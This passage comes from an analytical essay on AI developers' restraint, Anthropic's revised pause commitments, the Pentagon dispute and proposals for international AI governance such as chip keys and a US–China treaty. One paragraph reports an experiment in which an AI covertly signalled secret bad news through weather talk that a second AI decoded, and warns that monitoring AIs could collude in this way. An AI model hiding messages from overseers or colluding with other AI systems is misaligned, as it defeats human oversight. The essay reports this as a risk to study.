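|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
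| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

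The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 had changed the threshold to either a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automated research. For less capable models, Anthropic relies on measures that apply whatever competitors do, including safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons and a public risk report every three to six months.

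A promise to pause would set a developer back the most in a close race against a careless competitor, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case. Uncertainty also favours carrying on, because Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk. If Anthropic has four close rivals and each has an 80% chance of having contained the risk, the chance that all four have done so is about 41%. If Anthropic also has only a 60% chance of getting strong evidence about each careful rival, the chance that its promise applies falls to about 5%. Better verification could therefore make the promise apply much more often, even if no company became more careful.

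In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The addition, which the company described as mostly a clarification, leaves Anthropic free to pause when that is the right thing to do, but a rival can't plan around it because nobody outside the company knows when Anthropic would pause.

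### Security against theft

The policy also links a developer's security needs to its rivals' behaviour. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. It expects this to require roughly level 4 on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. Joint restraint could therefore reduce the security they need, but they would still need most of it if a single capable state stayed outside the regime.

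Anthropic itself promised only ambitious research into protection from the world's best-resourced attackers. The main security standard it was working towards in 2025 had excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A restrained developer that relied on these measures alone could not assume it was safe from a determined state.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned some of its commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

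Participants in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant pausing alone. One quoted an earlier explanation of the approach, in which a developer that reaches a certain capability must have certain protections in place and will delay if necessary. This participant thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception into this for when other companies do not delay. But the same explanation included a warning that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

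Anthropic's 2023 policy fairly clearly promised that the company would pause even if its rivals did not. It ruled out rivals' behaviour as an excuse for not pausing and made an exception only for a global emergency. Anthropic had also reserved the right to change the policy, and later changed it openly. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether that broke a promise.

Either way, the episode is a small example of Patell and Guest's type shift problem and suggests that a voluntary pledge is poor evidence of what a company will do years later. Anthropic's defenders could reply that a promise nobody expects a company to keep under pressure is worth little, and that a narrower one is easier to believe. That is a fair defense of the measures Anthropic now promises unconditionally, but not of the change to the pause, which required the most sacrifice of anything in the original policy and so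 would have let outsiders learn the most about the company's intentions.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company would allow the military any lawful use of its Claude models except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

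Anthropic's refusal was narrow. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. As far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models.

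The Defense Department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday to provide full access. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers the military and the second that the military needs its product. Anthropic refused the demand for full access.

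On 27 February, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to make the designation. Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that months of negotiation had reached an impasse over the two exceptions, and that neither the department nor the White House had yet contacted the company directly about the status of the talks. Amodei had earlier said the label was reserved for American adversaries and had never been applied to an American company. President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. News of an agreement between the Pentagon and OpenAI came at about the same time.

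The department has a serious argument. Elected governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters and courts for how they use force, and a military cannot depend on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic replied in a later statement that operational decisions belong to the military, and that its concern was with two broad areas of use. Limits on broad areas of use, agreed in advance, are less disruptive than a veto over individual operations. But they also restrict what a government may do within the law, and critics can question the company's right to impose them.

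The dispute shows that a restrained developer can quickly lose a major customer to a competitor. Askell and colleagues would describe Anthropic as highly exposed, because a rival could benefit from Anthropic's refusal without making a better model. How much the refusal limited the military depends on the terms other suppliers accepted.

Anthropic's case is much weaker evidence about security. No rival attacked the company because of its restraint, so the case cannot show whether a developer that gives up offensive work could survive an attack. But it does show that refusing to help with some military work can damage a company's relationship with its government, which is a complication for companies that rely on the state to deter foreign attackers.

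### Restraint for a company's own reasons

Some restraint in 2026 did not depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic placed limits on Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, because of what those models could do.

These decisions show that companies in a close race will sometimes hold back a product, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop developing AI. A developer that limits a release can still use the model internally, sell it to selected customers and train its successor. A developer that pauses training gives up more, because rivals can catch up during the pause.

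The two kinds of restraint also end under different conditions. A company that holds back because its safeguards are inadequate should resume once they work, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead allows it to resume once that lead is no longer significant, even if it has not solved the safety problem. Anyone assessing an announced pause should therefore find out what would end it.

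### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for using a lead in this way in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that racing to get well ahead of China would let the United States slow down later, at the most dangerous stage, and put extra work into controlling its systems. If the two countries were level, he thought, neither would dare to slow down.

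Amodei called for export controls in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei thought stopping AI was unrealistic because authoritarian states would keep developing it. He proposed that democracies instead deny those states advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use the extra time to develop AI more carefully. Under his proposal, common rules would restrain companies within the democracies.

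If the leader is 12 months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed, it can pause for six months and still be six months ahead. If export controls slow the rival by a quarter, the leader can pause for eight months and keep the same margin. The controls help more if they start early, because over two years in which both sides keep working, they would add six months to the lead.

A leading developer may never use its lead to pause. The pressure to restart grows as the lead shrinks during a pause, and a company or government can always find a reason to save its lead for a more dangerous stage. Anthropic's policy is unusual in promising to use a lead, but the company decides for itself whether the lead is significant. Theft could also wipe out the lead overnight.

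Export controls can also make a rival more fearful. A government targeted by them may be unable to tell a policy meant to buy time for safety from an attempt at domination. A modest lead might then cause the recklessness the leader hoped to avoid, as it can in Stafford and colleagues' model.

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, objects to his optimism and mocks his strategy as relying on humanity's record of pulling through at the last minute. Amodei's plan includes specific measures, but it also assumes that a few extra months or years would be enough to make powerful AI safe. If researchers needed decades, a lead of one or two years would make little difference.

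### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that racing to AGI is in a country's own interest. They argue that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe by making nuclear war more likely and leaving safety researchers too little time for useful work. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, so winning may be worth less than advocates of racing suppose. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk.

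An advocate of racing can reply that the last step requires a willing partner, and that if China would build AGI anyway, the United States can only win or lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about domination matter here because if losing does not mean subjugation, a country can risk offering cooperation and waiting for an answer. If it does, even a small chance that the offer fails may seem too dangerous.

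The two sides are closer on Amodei's plan than they first appear. A country that put safety first and kept a lead only to gain time for it might not be racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition. But its rival would see much the same chips, data centres and export controls whether or not the country was racing, and the rival's reaction could start a war.

Companies' behaviour so far supports part of each argument. Competition led Anthropic to weaken a promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Critics of racing would predict this, since fear of a race was enough to change the policy. Advocates of keeping a lead can point to the revised policy, in which Anthropic promises to delay alone only when it is ahead.

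### Pacing together

Most of the reasons for abandoning restraint would disappear if all the leading developers slowed down at once. In July 2026, leading AI figures asked the US government for help with pacing tools that would give developers a way to do this. The request did not commit any company to slowing down, but it was significant because people at each of the largest developers were willing to say publicly that the industry might need to.

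Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to hold back. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful. Courts are more tolerant of shared safety standards, so an agreement to test models in the same way would probably be legally safer than an agreement to stop training them.

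Conditional policies are one way around this obstacle. Without making a deal, each company can announce what it would do if others were careful. If every developer adopted Anthropic's second promise and could see that the others were keeping it, they might all settle at a high level of safety, but they might also settle at a low one, because each promises only to match the others. One company still has to go first, and it is at a disadvantage until the rest follow.

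A government can remove the legal risk by making the rules itself. Anthropic's policy favours this in the long run, with outside bodies judging whether each developer has shown that its systems are safe, and countries harmonising their standards. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards organisations could do some of the work voluntarily. The difficulty is that political institutions move slowly compared with AI, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An American law could also end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI without changing the race with China.

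## Central authority and the proposals to do without one

A country can restrain its own AI companies by law, but no law binds every country. Some writers conclude that restrained developers will be secure only when a central authority can stop anyone from building or using dangerous AI. Others think such an authority would be more dangerous than the rivals it controlled and have proposed ways to do without one. Each proposal has to specify who detects violations, who responds, and what happens to actors that refuse to join.

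### The case for a central authority

The case for a central authority assumes that attack takes fewer resources than defence and that a single attacker can do catastrophic harm. The Foresight Institute calls this "small kills all". Suppose ten states or companies could each cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. (This and the other examples in this section are illustrations, not estimates.) The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 63%. If one of the ten becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to about 60%. A restrained developer can't protect itself by behaving well, because almost all the danger comes from the others.

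Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. One of his examples is a nuclear weapon that anyone could build at home from ordinary materials. Deterrence would fail in that world, because among billions of people a few would use the weapon whatever the consequences. Bostrom argues that survival would require policing that can stop individuals before they act and a reliable way to enforce rules between countries. Under his definition, the singleton that did this could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship.

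Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give rough estimates of how soon competitors would catch up if leading AI developers paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

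They also doubt that better defences could replace such control, since software would probably be exposed for a while before defenders caught up, and some biological weapons may never have an affordable defence. An attacker could also start two pandemics at once against a country that had prepared for only one.

Superintelligence would also weaken retaliation, which works only if the victim survives and can find something to hit. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might build factories underground or in space, where rivals could not see them, and attack as soon as a new weapon was ready. The threat of retaliation would matter less to a more ruthless owner.

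### Objections to a central authority

A world government could stop every dangerous project only if it watched everyone who handled dangerous technology and could act quickly against any of them. The Foresight Institute points out that some of the individuals in this government might be malicious, and that their position would magnify the harm they could do. The more power an office carries, the harder people compete for it, and some of them will have bad intentions. Honest officials would also be targets for extortion.

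Automation makes a central authority more dangerous. Past tyrants needed soldiers and police to obey them, and people sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. Machines do not provide this check unless engineers build it in, and the Foresight Institute expects governments to deploy them before anyone knows how to do that.

Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race is more likely to end in tyranny. A private company would probably build superintelligence first, and between one and ten people might then control it. This is a good argument against the race, but it doesn't show that a central authority is safer than the decentralised proposals. Others argue that rulers with very advanced AI could keep everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing, so even slightly generous rulers might do it. But people who depended on that generosity would have no remedy if it ended.

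Another objection is that a central authority would be a single point of failure. The economist Robin Hanson warns that if one power ruled the world and destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too. When one country among many ruins itself, the others can carry on. This objection is weaker if the case for central authority is right that a single actor could destroy everyone, because a world with ten such actors already has ten single points of failure. With the earlier figures, a central authority would be the safer choice if its chance of causing a catastrophe was below about 9.6% a year. Nobody has experience from which to estimate that chance, and the calculation does not count a permanent tyranny that killed nobody as a catastrophe.

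Trying to create a central authority could also provoke a preventive attack from a nuclear-armed country that feared being conquered. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that the same could happen if people expected an AI system to take over the world, even if a takeover were impossible. A central authority created by treaty would cause less alarm than one created by conquest, though its members might still fight over who controlled it.

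### Distributed defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a well-known alternative to central authority in 2023 called "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The proposal would speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, without giving anyone control over everyone else. Each defender detects and blocks attacks on itself, and an actor that refuses to join loses only the protection.

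This approach suits a restrained developer well because nobody needs an offensive weapon to take part, but it does nothing to stop a rival from building one. In a later essay, Buterin suggested a fallback in case defence was too slow. Large AI chips would need approval every week from several international bodies, which could pause AI development for a year or two. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour one country. They would still have a power over the world's computing that no institution has today.

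The Foresight Institute's multipolar active shields go further because they can act against an attacker. Each party's shield monitors the other shields as well as the public. If one shield misuses its power, the rest combine to stop it, so no one has to trust any single part of the system.

It does require the honest parts to be stronger than the dishonest one. Suppose a rogue member controls a share s of all the force in the system, and each unit of attacking force can defeat k units of defending force. The rogue member wins if

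k × s > 1 − s, which simplifies to s > 1/(1 + k).

If attack and defence are equally effective, the rogue member needs more than half of the force. If attack is twice as effective, a third is enough, and if it is four times as effective, a fifth is enough. Multipolar shields are therefore weakest where attack has a large advantage over defence, which is the case that worries advocates of central authority. They are also hard to build in a world with two dominant military powers. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power to reach a balance. It finds some encouragement in the European order after the Peace of Westphalia, which had many independent powers and lasted for centuries before it collapsed.

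AI systems would probably do much of the monitoring, and they might collude. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system with secret bad news about Microsoft gave investment advice. The system was not allowed to reveal the news but could talk about the weather. It mentioned clouds on the horizon, which meant nothing to human readers, but a second AI system inferred that the news was bad. Shields belonging to two rival states could exchange messages in the same way without either state noticing.

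### Raising the attacker's risk

Order can sometimes hold without a central authority if attackers expect to be caught and to suffer for it. A defender can expose an attack by noticing any one of its steps. If an attack has ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure is about 65%. Bigger attacks usually involve more people and more steps, so the worst ones may also be the easiest to notice.

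The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell use the term "covert adversary" for someone who cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough. If D is the chance of exposure, G the gain from an unexposed attack and L the loss after exposure, such an attacker holds back when

D × L > (1 − D) × G.

With a 65% chance of exposure, a loss a little over half the size of the gain is enough to deter the attack. If AI cuts the attack from ten steps to three, the chance of exposure falls to 27%, and the loss has to be about 2.7 times the gain to deter it.

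Somebody still has to impose the loss. Between countries, a restrained state could help by imposing sanctions, but sanctions would have little effect on an attacker that did not care about losses or that finished its attack before anyone could respond.

### Watching without seeing everything

Distributed defence needs extensive monitoring. The Foresight Institute notes that monitoring for nuclear tests hardly intrudes on private life, because ordinary people have no reason to do anything that resembles one. Future weapons made from biological molecules may come from small laboratories with general-purpose equipment, so searching for them would involve monitoring many innocent people.

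Eric Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which observers learn only what they need to know for security. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else in it. Software can do something similar with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a suspect appears in a picture.

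For a restrained state, this could reduce the danger that inspections give an attacker a list of targets. But a system that hides most of what it sees is also hard to check. The other shields can see when one of them attacks someone, but they may never find out if it secretly passes on private information. False alarms would also expose people. A system that checked 10 million laboratory procedures a year and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would reveal the details of 1,000 harmless ones.

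As a simpler first step, the Foresight Institute suggests putting a recorder on every drone that can kill people. The footage would become public after perhaps twenty years, and later agreements could shorten the delay. This would discourage some abuses, but twenty years is much too long for a state that wants to know whether its rival is preparing an attack.

Structured transparency only helps with detection. Its users also have to agree on a list of what should trigger an alarm, and whoever controls that list has some of the power of a central authority. For example, a government could add political meetings to a list that began with pathogens.

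### Chips that need a rival's approval

Control over chips would let a state stop a rival's AI project without attacking it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals, including one by Aarne and Petrie, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any one state could halt AI development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention similar options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters.

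The number of states that have to agree to a shutdown makes a big difference. Suppose ten states hold keys. Each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to stop a harmless project, out of fear or for its own advantage. If a project is dangerous, each has a 60% chance of recognising this and acting.

| States needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
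|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Three | 7% | 99% |
| Six | 0.01% | 63% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Three looks like the best number here, but states do not decide independently. Three allies could switch off a harmless project whenever it suited them, and eight could protect a dangerous one.

Shared keys let each state stop the others but not command them, as a world government could. Using them also does much less damage than a missile. But they work only on chips that have the locks, and an actor that refuses to join can keep using its old chips or make its own. A rival that relied on AI for its defences might also treat a shutdown as the start of an attack.

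### A multi-sovereign version of MAIM

One proposal keeps MAIM's mutual threats of sabotage but adds an international organisation that would control most of the compute used for advanced AI. The organisation would develop AI at a few secure sites, monitor how members used it and cut off members that broke the rules. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority a few years after the Second World War.

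Member states would keep their own means of stopping the organisation. If about 30% of them agreed, they could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy a data centre.

Advocates of this version argue that ordinary MAIM does not stop another race. Two states with equally good AI could still compete to automate their factories, armies and government offices, and the one that kept the fewest people in charge would move fastest. An organisation that monitored how everyone used AI could slow this race too. It could also share the benefits, which would give states a reason to join.

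This comes very close to a central authority. The organisation would have the best AI and most of the chips, and its members could restrain it only while their switches and weapons still worked. If the organisation's AI systems became much more capable than the members' own, those systems might find a way to disable both. Advocates would let the organisation use advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences, but its members would have to detect any breach.

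States that stayed outside would face pressure to join, including warnings about what kind of AI project would provoke an attack. The multi-sovereign version therefore needs some members to keep missiles or other means of sabotage.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the most detailed plan for an agreement between states. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continued to use existing AI systems.

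| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

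Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the last rule by accident. That many chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Some models trained before the treaty was written used more compute than the upper limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3.

The draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI falls threefold each year. After five years, a permitted run could match one that had needed 243 times as much compute. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits effective. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments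 to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto any decision. A technical body would carry out the daily work and could tighten limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The veto leaves a serious gap in inspections. Members could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the host would have to admit inspectors, within 24 hours, only if the whole council agreed. Either great power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block action over biological weapons. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and see everything the technical body learns.

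It also allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A member would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the treaty as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Enforcement between those two countries would therefore depend on much the same threats as MAIM, though with clearer rules about what triggers them.

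### Countries outside the treaty

States that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored sites under the current draft, although Scher and colleagues say members could withdraw that access. A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face the same Protective Actions as a member.

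Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its legal status is disputed. It is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, yet it admits international inspectors under an agreement that also involves the United States. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

To a small restrained country, this treaty would look much like a central authority run by the United States and China. The country would gain protection from reckless outsiders, but it would have no vote on the limits and no realistic way to punish either power for breaking them. The draft allows the council to add members, and countries with a lot of influence over AI might bargain for a seat.

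The treaty would also leave much of today's offensive capability in place. It limits the training of new models, but systems such as Claude Mythos Preview can already carry out complex simulated cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues warn that the world should stop training more capable models before one is dangerous simply to run, because governments would then have to monitor everyday use as well as training. They suggest that the United States and China could begin with smaller steps, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries could make this promise without giving up much, but neither could easily check before an attack whether the other intended to keep it.

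### Ending the agreement

A restrained state also has to think about how an agreement ends. It may be in danger if a rival suddenly leaves the agreement, or if an outsider overtakes it while it cannot leave. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit training compute, and pessimistically assumes that they cannot switch off each other's chips. These countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An end date for the limits would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race again. A panel of experts could judge when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with the panel about which risks mattered. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which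 a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Members would have to give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider acquired enough chips and started building, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

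The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice before a member withdraws. An outsider that built a data centre in four months could therefore use it for eight months before the members were free to respond by racing. But a long notice period also gives members more warning when one of them wants to leave. The treaty also allows members to attack an outsider's project, and it requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Finke's shorter period makes more sense if nobody can enforce such rules.

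One possible condition for lifting the draft's ban is a single, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence with due caution, rather than freedom for every country to build what it likes. The ban might then only have postponed the struggle over who controls a central authority.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

All of these agreements depend on the rival taking part. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* proposes pressuring it into an arrangement that benefits both sides. The aim is for each side to have strong defences that the other can inspect. Drexler expects advanced AI to make such defences possible, and thinks states race mainly because they have not seriously considered that option. His payoffs are below, with the row player's listed first.

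| | Rival seeks defensive stability | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Seek defensive stability** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **Seek domination** | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

Drexler argues that informed states which trusted each other would choose to cooperate, but the numbers alone do not support this. If the uncertain outcome in the last cell averages 0, seeking domination gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

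Inspections can change that. Suppose a state secretly seeks domination, and its rival has probability d of noticing in time. If the rival notices, both sides return to an arms race worth 0 on average. Cheating is therefore worth 100 × (1 − d) and cooperation is worth 95, so cooperation is better once d is above 5%. Very weak inspections would be enough, but only because Drexler values domination only slightly above cooperation. He admits that his figures count material welfare and may undervalue goals such as regaining sacred national territory. For a state that valued domination at 200, the chance of detection would have to exceed 52.5%.

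Much of the pressure would come from the dangers of the arms race. Drexler borrows Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish, and a warning, which describes what someone would do anyway. A state could warn its rival that continued racing might destroy them both. Such a warning would be more believable and less provocative than a threat. The state could also appeal to officials on the other side who already preferred cooperation. Arms manufacturers might oppose the proposal less than they oppose disarmament, because they would have defensive systems to build.

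If a rival understood that mutual security was possible and still rejected it, Drexler would take this as a sign of hostile intent and expect the other side to arm more heavily in response. But it is hard to know what a rival understands. A government might refuse because it doubted that the defences would work, which is reasonable when nobody has built them. Treating its refusal as hostile could restart the race.

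A restrained state can also put pressure on a rival through trade. A coalition could reduce the rival's access to its members' markets in steps as the rival's AI became more dangerous, and restore access if the rival slowed down. Companies that lost business might then lobby their own government for restraint, as British merchants did when they opposed conflict with the American colonies. This would probably work best early on, since a country with very advanced AI might need less from its trading partners.

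### Where central power returns

The table sets out how each proposal answers the three questions. It leaves out structured transparency, which only helps with detection.

| Proposal | Who detects a violation | Who responds | What happens to an actor that refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | The authority | The authority | The authority forces it to obey |
| Defensive acceleration | Each defender | Each defender, by protecting itself | Nothing, unless others cut ties with it |
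| Multipolar shields | All the shields | The other shields together | The shields police it anyway |
| Shared chip keys | Inspectors and monitoring devices | States that hold enough keys | It keeps any chips without locks |
| Multi-sovereign MAIM | The organisation and its members | Either of them | Members press it to join, and may attack its projects |
| Draft treaty | Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | The council, or any member | It loses access to chips and may face attack |
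| Coercive cooperation | Both sides, through agreed checks | Each side | Its rival presses it and arms more heavily |

Every proposal that can force an actor not to build dangerous AI depends on someone with the power to coerce it. Defensive acceleration doesn't need such a power, but it leaves the actor free to build. How much that matters depends on the offence-defence balance. If a defender can survive an attack, it can leave a hostile neighbour alone, as countries usually do now. If one successful attack would destroy everyone, no defender can safely do that, and the case for some kind of central power is much stronger.

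Dividing the power would still help, because a state that could only veto its rivals' largest AI projects would have much less scope for tyranny than a world government with the best AI and its own army. Shared keys and the draft treaty's council both work through vetoes, though the treaty also permits force. But a veto can protect violators as well as their victims.

A restrained state does not have to provide all the coercion itself. If states shared chip keys, it could hold one and keep no other means of stopping a rival's project, and in a trade coalition it would need only its markets. The draft treaty and the multi-sovereign version of MAIM let some members do without cyberweapons or missiles, but others must have them. The restrained members have to trust those others to act when necessary and to stop afterwards. Coercive cooperation requires more of a state acting alone, because its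 warning that it will arm if the rival refuses is believable only if it is still able to arm.
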